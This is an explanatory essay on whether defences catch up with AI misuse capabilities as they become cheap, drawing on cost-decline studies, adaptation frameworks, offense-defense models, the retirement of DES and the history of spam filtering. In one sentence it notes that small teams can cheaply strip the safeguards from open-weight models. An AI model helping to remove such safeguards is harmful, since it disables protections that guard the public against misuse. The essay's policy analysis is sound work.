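# Does society's adaptation make an AI capability less dangerous by the time it is cheap?

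## What do "cheap capability" and "societal adaptation" mean?

Societal adaptation to artificial intelligence means the changes that people, companies and governments make outside an AI model to reduce the harm it can do. Examples include spam filters, bank checks on unusual payments, faster software updates and laws against new kinds of fraud. An ability that only the leading laboratories' models have today usually becomes cheap and widely available within months or a few years. By then, defences may have improved enough to make the ability less dangerous than it was when new, or they may have lagged behind. For some abilities, such as help with building a biological weapon, researchers disagree about whether defences can ever catch up.

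The ability to answer hard science questions is harmless, and its price has fallen in the usual way. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, and in early 2025 a score of 75% was close to the best by any public model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that a reasoning model OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 could reach that score for an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price of answering a million questions had fallen from about $300,000 to about $400.

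### The frontier and a fixed capability

The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given date, so it advances as better models appear. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond or being able to find a certain class of software flaw, regardless of who has it or when. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses this distinction to separate two jobs for government. Officials can track how close anyone is to human-level AI by watching the few largest computing clusters. But to stop a novice from hacking the power grid, they have to restrict a fixed capability, which means watching more people as its cost falls.

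Toner compares this with an imaginary nuclear technology in which a bomb needs less uranium each year. At first, a state could track large uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually, it would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. This never happened with real bombs, but she writes that an AI task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

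Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread with a small model. An actor spends an amount *i* on the computing needed to train an AI system. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance *p*:

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Here *f_h* stands for the hardware and *f_a* for the algorithms. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same money buys more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. They also describe an access effect, in which more actors can reach a given level of performance because it costs less.

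By their figures for image recognition, AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. Together, these trends imply a roughly 160-fold fall in cost over four years. The actual cost of training a system to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, fell about 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

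Pilz and colleagues imagine a large laboratory, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a "Capability X" that requires a certain level of performance. The laboratory reaches X first, the company later and the individual last. By the time the individual reaches X, the laboratory is far past it, because its own budget also buys more than it used to.

That lead helps defenders, because a firm with a stronger model can look for weaknesses before anyone with a weaker one exploits them. But the lead can disappear once performance nears a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and at that level more spending brings almost no improvement, so smaller actors catch up. A stronger model also doesn't always help the defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for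 a toxic agent that somebody designed with a less capable one.

Most people who use an AI ability never train a model. They pay a company for access or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, run and modify. A company that sells access can refuse requests, look for abuse and close accounts. It can't control a downloaded copy this way, and small teams can often remove the built-in safeguards at little cost. So an ability can be cheap while a few firms still control it, but it becomes much harder to contain once an open-weight model has it too.

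### How fast capabilities become cheap

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. It fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold) and more slowly in games (7- to 10-fold). The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models have just reached a given score, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for something new before competition drives the price down. This timing is bad for defenders, who have had the least time to prepare when the price is falling fastest.

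The 13-fold figure is an average over a few tests, and other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found yearly falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and about 25-fold on another, along with an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold. Benchmark prices also leave out much of what work costs in practice. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that a business also pays for retries, checking and the person who signs off the result, and expected that total to fall far more slowly. The objection probably applies less to fraud. Someone who sends a million scam messages can skip most of the checking because a bad message costs them almost nothing.

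Open-weight models trail the frontier by months. Epoch AI, the research group that published the price figures, found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives a newer count, from 3 December. For each major open-weight release, he measured the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind.

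How far open models lag behind depends on the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a lag of about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data and inflate the scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about flat-pack furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability.

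The largest open-weight models still need expensive machines. For models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports a lag of a year or less. All these counts start from a model's public release, and as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

### Adaptation, followed through one phishing attack

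*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Because the definition holds capability and spread fixed, it excludes reductions in harm that come from a company training its model to refuse criminals or keeping the model private. Bernardi and colleagues call those steps capability-modifying interventions. They compare these interventions to cutting emissions, and adaptation to building for a warmer climate.

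They break the route from an AI system to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their example is spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for a specific person. A company develops a general-purpose model that writes persuasive text, and the model becomes available to the public. A criminal uses it to send tailored emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the firm's confidential files. The impact occurs when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people die as a result.

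Adaptation starts at the third stage, after the model has been released. Before the criminal sends anything, the manufacturer can make its employees' names and addresses hard to find, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter the criminal. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance. Once the emails are sent, the firm relies on defence: staff training, software that flags suspicious messages, and a rule that only a few people can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal gets in anyway, only remedy remains. The firm might have planted false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it bought. The government might discourage engineers from working for the buyer, since blueprints are often of little use without people who know how to read them.

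Hardening, the part of adaptation that makes a target harder to attack successfully, is mostly defence in this sense. Adaptation also includes reducing the harm from attacks that succeed, as a bank does when it refunds a fraud victim.

Some adaptation happens by itself, as people grow wary. Bernardi and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They cite pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom, which rose and then fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns as well as more careful pedestrians. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt, as distinct from the changes it has already made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include the ability to resist, absorb and recover from shocks, and describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

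### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is Toner's term for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people can see what criminals will soon be able to do and have a chance to prepare. On the figures above, the buffer lasts between two months and a year for most capabilities.

Laboratories can give society more time to adapt by delaying the wide release of a new capability. Toner supports this as long as nobody mistakes the delay for a permanent barrier. Researchers can also forecast a capability before it arrives so that preparation starts sooner, but this only helps if somebody passes on the warning. If a laboratory keeps a capability private for six months and doesn't warn anyone, power companies and hospitals gain nothing from those months.

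A buffer can also be shorter than the lag suggests. Toner says someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no warning. Society can also fail to use the time well. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares the buffer to a Covid-19 lockdown, which gives people time but works only if there is a plan for ending it.

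### Less dangerous per use, or less harmful in total?

"Less dangerous by the time it is cheap" can mean two different things. Total harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success:

*H = N × s × d*

The danger per use is *s × d*, the expected harm from one attempt. Avoidance lowers *N*, defence lowers *s* and remedy lowers *d*, while the access effect raises *N*. An ability can therefore become much safer per use while the total harm grows.

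Suppose, for illustration, that criminals run 1,000 phishing campaigns in a year and 5% succeed, which makes 50 break-ins. Over the next year, filters and training cut the success rate to 0.5%, so each campaign is a tenth as dangerous. If the cost of a campaign also falls 13-fold and criminals spend the same amount of money, they run 13,000 campaigns and break in 65 times. If costs kept falling that fast and spending stayed the same, defences would have to cut the danger per campaign by about 92% every year to keep the number of break-ins from rising.

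Attacks probably do not multiply that fast in practice. A criminal also needs targets, time and ways to move stolen money, and none of these becomes 13 times easier to get in a year. Where these are the main limits on attacks, cheaper AI adds few attempts and modest defences may be enough, but they may not be where the main limit was the price of AI. Each case needs its own evidence on how many attacks took place as well as how many succeeded.

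The product is also misleading when a single success would be a catastrophe, as with an engineered pandemic. The relevant measure is then the chance of at least one success, which is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N* if the attempts are independent. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, ten attempts carry a risk of about 0.1%. A thousand attempts carry a risk of nearly 10%, and defences would have to cut the chance per attempt a hundredfold to bring the risk back to 0.1%. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) allows for improved defences, since the same capability can fall above or below its risk threshold depending on how resilient society is at the time of release.

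## Does danger depend on a capability's level or on the defences it meets?

On the level view, some capabilities are dangerous at a fixed level of ability, whatever the date. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would be as dangerous in 2036 as in 2026. On the gap view, danger depends on how far a capability exceeds the defences of its time, so better defences can reduce the danger even if the capability stays the same.

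The people who hold these views all agree that defences matter, and the harm formula makes it easier to see where they part. Whether an attack succeeds depends on both the attacker's capability *a* and the defences *D*, so the formula becomes:

*H = N × s(a, D) × d*

As before, *N* is the number of attempts, *s* is the chance that one succeeds and *d* is the loss from each success. On the gap view, defences (*D*) should improve until *s* is small, even though a cheap capability also raises *N*. On the level view, there are a few capabilities for which no affordable *D* makes *s* small enough, or for which *d* is so large that even a tiny *s* is too much. The level view is therefore a prediction about defences, so evidence about them can count for or against it.

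As with the phishing campaigns, better defences don't guarantee less harm. If attempts rise 100-fold while the success rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the number of successes stays the same. Adaptation makes society safer overall only if it cuts the success rate by a larger factor than attempts grow.

### Why defences might catch up

Toner agrees that AI could make very harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, that society can't reliably stop them today and that a single one could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep models that can do this out of most people's hands indefinitely. Since a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, she expects that policy to become steadily more intrusive and to fail anyway.

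Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer for defence. Governments could warn the companies that run power and water systems about the attacks they will soon face, and help them change their security practices. Software firms could build the best models' capabilities into widely used defensive products before attackers get them. Officials could also plan how to restore services after a major attack. Toner offers these ideas as a sketch, since she isn't a security expert. Much of the work needs no AI.

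But she writes that she wouldn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil. Even a single threat could cause huge damage if infrastructure companies proved very hard to reform. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. So someone can hold the gap view about misuse and still expect things to go badly.

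Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, are more optimistic in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are known for arguing that AI is a "normal" technology that will change the economy slowly, because firms take a long time to reorganise around new tools. They don't apply that argument to crime, because an attacker can use a new tool without reorganising anything. Their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given tool, and on how much society invests in withstanding attacks.

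Computer worms spread across the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage. Society responded by strengthening its defences rather than restricting access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their code automatically, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes.

Kapoor and Narayanan's closest precedent for AI hacking is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs to another program and records which ones make it crash. A crash often reveals a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download one. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that early fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster. But fuzzers later became a standard defensive tool, and a project called OSS-Fuzz now uses them to protect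 important open-source software. Kapoor and Narayanan say this happened because the defence side funded much of the work on these tools and because developers have deeper access to their own systems than outsiders do.

Fuzzers are good evidence for the gap view, because the capability was superhuman, free and available to criminals. They are an imperfect guide to AI, though, because a fuzzer reports a crash that a skilled person usually has to turn into a working attack, and an AI model can do some of that work. Anthropic notes that the improvements that made its Mythos Preview model better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. The history of fuzzers shows that defenders can cope with automatic bug-finding, but it is weaker evidence that they can cope with automatic attacks.

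Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the earlier transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and think these organisations will need outside help. But they worry that restricting a tool can block the defence as well as the attack. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and sought a way to read all private messages, because it feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

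### Why some levels might stay dangerous

Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider it debatable whether to restrict it. They would limit it if it favours attackers and the harm can grow to a catastrophic scale, and they put biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in this group.

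Their argument about infrastructure concerns the patch gap, the time between a software fix becoming public and reaching users. In power and water systems, it can last for years or decades. Operators may be unable to stop a plant to install the fix, the software's developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. Operators have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. Damage can also be slow to repair. Hackers could switch many digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, some of which take years to replace.

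This is a strong argument for expecting slow adaptation, but it doesn't show that a given level of capability will always be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast infrastructure with the Chrome browser, which is harder to attack because it is updated often. If utilities replaced their old systems, the same hacking ability would threaten them less. Their biological argument comes closer to showing that danger depends on the capability's level, because a pathogen copies itself while researchers look for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure.

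In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would work out the method. Governments could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real atomic bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

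Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some point technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

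The more damage one successful attack does, the less easy attacks need to be before they threaten everyone. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who work for a year and produce one bulky nuclear device. Terrorism would become a much greater threat, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. In the formula, *s* and *N* are the same in both cases and only *d* differs. Society can't count on *N* being zero, because in a large enough population a few people will want to carry out such an attack, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity.

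Bostrom also writes that vulnerabilities can close. Easy nuclear bombs would stop being a danger once some protective technology made it reasonably affordable to prevent them from causing unacceptable damage. If no such technology is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. His argument is therefore compatible with the gap view, but he warns that the gap may never close for some inventions.

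The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether past technologies are a guide to AI. Guns led to better armour, lockpicks to better locks and computer viruses to antivirus software, and each contest settled into a new balance. He contrasts this history with the view of people who expect AI to start improving itself, which no earlier technology could do. One of them, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote their essay as a reply, Thompson sides with the view that AI is "abnormal". He argues that AI models develop new abilities that even their developers don't expect, and that this can justify stopping companies from selling a product.

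The argument matters for the gap view because nobody can prepare for a capability they don't know about. But a capability that surprises its developers may no longer surprise others when it becomes cheap months later, so the argument's importance depends on how often a capability goes unnoticed throughout the adaptation buffer. Pilz and colleagues think that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may come to light only after a model is widely available, when criminals can find them too.

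### Detection and prevention

Some defences hold up better than others as attackers improve. Detection means spotting an attack and stopping it, as a fraud monitor does, while prevention means removing the opportunity for one. If a company takes away an AI agent's permission to make payments, nobody can trick the agent into paying them, however clever the trick.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, built a mathematical model of this difference. The two Federal Reserve researchers consider a contest in which both attackers and defenders use AI. The attacker's capability grows at a rate *g* from a starting level *a₀*. A detector that catches today's attacks will miss those of a stronger attacker, so the defender has to expand detection in proportion to the attacker's capability. If *k* is the cost of detection per unit of that capability and *r* is the discount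 rate (the rate at which the defender marks down future costs), the total cost in today's money is:

*C = k × a₀ / (r − g)*

As *g* approaches *r*, the cost grows without limit. Removing the opening costs a fixed sum regardless of *g*. The numbers below use Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values of *r* = 10%, *k* = 0.5, *a₀* = 1 and a removal cost of 2.

| Growth in attacker capability | Cost of detection | Cost of removing the opening |
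|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 2 |
| 9% | 50 | 2 |

Much hardening falls between these extremes, since it makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out. In the model, the remaining risk is proportional to *a × e^(−θP)*, where *a* is the attacker's capability, *P* is the amount of hardening and *θ* is how well it works. Each time the attacker's capability doubles, the defender can restore the previous risk by adding a fixed amount of hardening. After ten doublings, the defender has added ten of these amounts, while a defender who relies on detection needs about a thousand times as much detection as at the start.

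That advantage weakens if stronger attackers also find new openings. The defender then has more openings to close, and the effort needed for hardening grows in proportion to the attacker's capability, as it does for detection. Nagaraj and Lee find that the risk falls towards zero if defenders close openings quickly and start from a strong position. If they start late against an attacker who is already capable, their hardening wears away and the risk grows out of control. This supports Toner's emphasis on using the buffer, because the outcome can depend on where the two sides start.

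The model holds the price of detection constant, but cheaper AI should also make monitoring cheaper, which favours the defender. If that price falls at a rate *h*, the denominator becomes *r − g + h*, and detection can remain affordable even against a fast-improving attacker. Nagaraj and Lee also stress that the two costs in the table pay for different kinds of protection. Detection limits harm that people can reverse, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank can recall, and removal prevents harm that they can't. A bank therefore shouldn't treat the table as a reason to stop monitoring. Many openings also can't be removed. For example, a hospital has to accept email from strangers.

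For a fixed capability, *g* is zero. A filter that reliably catches the output of one old model will keep catching it, however many people download the model. But attackers may change how they use the old model or switch to a newer one, so a defence that has caught up with an old capability can still fail against them.

### What happens when both sides get stronger

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that if AI doubles the strength of attackers and defenders alike, the success an attacker can expect will often still change. They write this expected success as a function *F(A, D)*, where *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* is the defender's. Scholars of war often express the balance between attack and defence as a ratio. For instance, they might say that an attacker needs to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, which implies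 that $6 million would just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

Their simplest example is a border wall. A wall along half the border does little, because the attacker goes around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts along part of its eastern border, didn't cover the border with Belgium, and Germany took advantage of this when it invaded in 1940. Cost seems to have been a major reason for the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, the defenders might have done better.

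The search for software flaws can follow the same pattern. When attacker and defender both begin to find more flaws, the attacker gains first, because most of the flaws it finds are ones the defender has missed. Later, the defender has found almost all of them, and little remains to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, describes the end point, where the defender has found every discoverable flaw.

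The number of flaws an attacker can use depends on how many the defender repairs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find a share *p* of them. If the defender fixes a share *q* of the flaws it finds, the attacker can still use 100 × *p* × (1 − *qp*) flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes half |
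|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better bug-finding makes the program more dangerous at first and then much safer, provided the defender fixes every bug it finds. If the defender fixes only half, the program only becomes more dangerous. The same AI could therefore make a browser company safer and a water utility less safe in the same year. The calculation favours defenders in one respect, because it leaves out the new flaws that programmers add whenever they write more code.

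The pattern also depends on whether a defender can ever cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the conditions for this pattern, though defence against drone swarms may.

Near a performance ceiling, a well-funded defender also loses the advantage of a better model. Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings, where a model has already extracted all the useful information from its data, from practical ones, where higher accuracy no longer makes a difference in use. For example, a device that understands only a fixed set of spoken commands gains nothing from a model that recognises rare words.

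When attackers and defenders have both reached a capability's ceiling, a rich defender may still have an advantage because it can run more copies of the model or run them faster. Otherwise, the result depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. In software, both sides can find every flaw at the ceiling, so a defender who repairs flaws promptly wins without a better model. With fake messages, the attacker may have the advantage, because a detector cannot distinguish a perfect copy from a genuine message.

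### How breaking DES became mostly harmless

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is the strongest example for the gap view. The US government adopted this method of scrambling data in 1977, and banks came to rely on it. Its 56-bit key had about 72 quadrillion possible values, and anyone who could try them all could read the message. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days, and computing has become far cheaper since.

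Breaking DES is a fixed capability, and many more people can do it now than in 1998. It does little harm because most organisations stopped using DES. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, became the US standard in 2001 and has keys of at least 128 bits, which is 72 more than DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it would take at least 144 years to make up the difference. Someone might find a quicker method than trying every key, but cheaper computers alone are no longer much of a threat.

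In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, the new standard was prevention, since nobody had to detect code-breakers or keep pace with them. Defenders also had unusually clear warning, because cryptographers had criticised the short key since the 1970s and anyone could estimate from the price of computing when a search would become affordable. Defenders rarely get such precise warning of a new AI capability.

Replacing DES couldn't protect messages that someone had already copied. If a spy agency had recorded DES-encrypted messages in 1985 without being able to read them, it could read them once it had a fast enough machine. Most old messages no longer matter, since a payment order from 1985 is worthless to a thief, but the name of an informant may still get someone killed. Any organisation that kept using DES also became easier to attack each year, even as the average user became safer.

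### When the gap view should hold

The gap view is most plausible when defenders learn of a capability early and can protect most targets before it becomes cheap. Open-weight models are often less than a year behind the frontier. That may be long enough to protect software that updates itself within days, but it is too short for control systems that operators leave unpatched for years. If attackers can choose their targets, average protection matters less than how many weak targets remain.

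It also helps if defenders can remove the vulnerability, as they did with DES. If they can only detect attacks, they have to keep improving about as fast as the attackers do, at a price they can afford. In either case, total danger falls only if the danger per attempt falls faster than the number of attempts grows, which is easier to achieve when something other than the price of AI limits the attackers.

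Society also needs to survive its early failures. Companies learned to stop computer worms by studying the ones that had got through, and the losses were bad but bearable. Society can't learn this way if the first successful attack could kill millions of people, so the defences must already work when the capability arrives. This is why biology is the hardest case for the gap view.

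## What stopped almost free spam from making email unusable?

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or spread malicious software. It was one of the first online abuses that almost anyone could afford. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) put the cost of advertising by post at $250 to $1,000 per thousand people, while a spammer could pay someone under $80 to send a million emails. They also cite an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day.

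Email stayed usable because defenders made nearly all spam fail. They blocked the computers that sent it, trained software to recognise it and eventually made senders prove who they were. Some of the most effective work was done outside email, against the bank accounts that received customers' payments.

### Blocklists and keyword rules

A blocklist is a shared list of the network addresses of computers that have recently sent spam. Mail servers check the list and refuse mail from those addresses. This worked against spammers who sent everything from a few machines of their own, so they began sending through other people's computers. According to Kanich and colleagues, blocklists drove spammers to create modern botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. Blocklists therefore gave criminals a new reason to break into home computers.

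Kanich and colleagues monitored one blocklist for about two weeks in spring 2008, when it held four to six million IP addresses at any time. After an infected computer's address appeared on the list, most email domains accepted a smaller share of its messages, though other defences may explain part of the fall. Many small domains seemed to have no effective protection.

Early filters also looked for suspicious words, such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), spammers soon wrote "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe" instead. Suspicious words also appear in legitimate mail. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham found that searching for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose about four a week.

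Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind. The last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives, or legitimate messages marked as spam.

### Filters that learn from examples

A Bayesian filter learns which words suggest spam from messages that people have already sorted. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained one on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998). Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk. When they added phrases such as "only $" and clues from outside the text, such as the time of sending and whether the sender had a university address, it caught 98.3% and flagged no legitimate mail as junk.

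The filter did less well when tested on all the mail one person received in a week, catching 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly blocking three of 177 legitimate ones. Those three mattered little, since one was spam that somebody had forwarded with a comment and the others were news stories about hype in the search engine industry.

Graham's version was simpler. He collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and gave each word a score between 0 and 1 according to how much more often it appeared in spam. The computer code for bright red text turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. For each new message, his program took the 15 words with the most extreme scores and combined them:

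*P = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / (p₁ × p₂ × … + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …)*

Here *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the scores of the individual words, and *P* is the probability that the message is spam. The formula treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common.

Suppose "offer" appears in 800 of the 4,000 spam messages and 200 of the 4,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 800 / (800 + 200), or 0.8. Suppose also that "click" scores 0.9 and "meeting" scores 0.1. A message that contains "offer" and "click" gets:

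*P = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97*

If the message also contains "meeting", the probability falls to 0.8. Graham's filter blocked anything above 0.9, so it would stop the message without "meeting" and deliver the one with it. (He also counted each use of a word in legitimate mail twice to avoid blocking such mail, which this example leaves out.) On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than five in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones.

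### Choosing the cutoff

The filter would block both messages in the example with a cutoff of 0.7 and deliver both with a cutoff of 0.99. A higher cutoff lets more spam through, and a lower one blocks more legitimate mail.

The right cutoff depends on how much worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to receive a spam message. Call this ratio *k*. If a message has probability *P* of being spam, delivering it has an expected cost of *P* and blocking it has an expected cost of *k* × (1 − *P*). Blocking is better when:

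*P > k / (k + 1)*

Graham thought losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad for most users as receiving a spam message, which gives a cutoff of 0.91, close to the one he used. Sahami and colleagues used 0.999, which amounts to treating a lost message as 999 times as bad. The invented figures below show what happens to 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones as the cutoff changes. The last two columns count each delivered spam message as one unit of harm.

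| Cutoff | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail lost | Total cost if a lost message is 10 times as bad | Total cost if it is 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 700 | 60,100 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 10 | 350 | 10,250 |
| 0.99 | 490 | 2 | 510 | 2,490 |
| 0.999 | 890 | 1 | 900 | 1,890 |

Someone who mostly receives newsletters might be happy with a spam cutoff of 0.9, while a lawyer waiting for a court notice would want 0.999. A better filter lets through less spam and blocks fewer legitimate emails, so the choice of cutoff matters less. Graham found that few of his messages scored near the middle, so the exact cutoff made little difference to him. But he saw a danger in good filters, because people who trust them stop checking the spam folder and miss the occasional legitimate email there.

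### How spammers tried to get past the filters

Graham compared most earlier defences to pesticides that breed resistant insects. He expected learning filters to last longer because they could learn from the spammers' tricks. Once a few people had marked "V1agra" messages as spam, the misspelling became stronger evidence of spam than "Viagra", because honest people almost never write "V1agra".

A year later, Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that spammers could still beat such a filter only by adding innocent words or using fewer suspicious ones. Spammers were trying both, but his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Innocent words are hard to choose when each person's filter has learned from that person's own mail. One spam message got past Graham's filter because it happened to mention programming languages and a friend's surname, but those words would not have helped it get past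 a florist's filter. Mozilla soon built basic junk-mail sorting into its free email program, so people no longer had to write their own filters.

Spammers also made every message different to defeat filters that looked for exact copies. The Storm botnet, which Kanich and colleagues studied, sent its infected computers a template and lists of words to insert, and each computer assembled a new message for each address.

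Graham expected spammers to end up sending something like a friendly one-line note with a link. This would be harder to catch but would also sell less, because the lurid promises that made spam easy to detect also attracted customers. The filter could therefore reduce a spammer's income even from messages that got through. This argument is weaker for fraud, where an ordinary-looking message may work better than a lurid one, and AI can now write such messages cheaply.

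### Checking the sender

A large email provider can also judge a message by its sender's record, known as sender reputation. If thousands of people report mail from one domain as spam, the provider can block that domain's next message regardless of its content. But email's original design lets a sender put any name in the "From" line. Unless the provider can check that name, a spammer can use a bank's name to benefit from its good reputation, and the bank may be blamed for the spam.

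Three technical standards deal with this problem. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that are allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. This check often fails for forwarded messages, because they arrive from a server that isn't on the list.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) instead attaches a digital signature to the message. The sending server creates the signature with a secret key, and the receiver checks it against a public key that the domain's owner publishes. The signature usually survives forwarding, but it stops matching if anyone changes the signed parts of the message.

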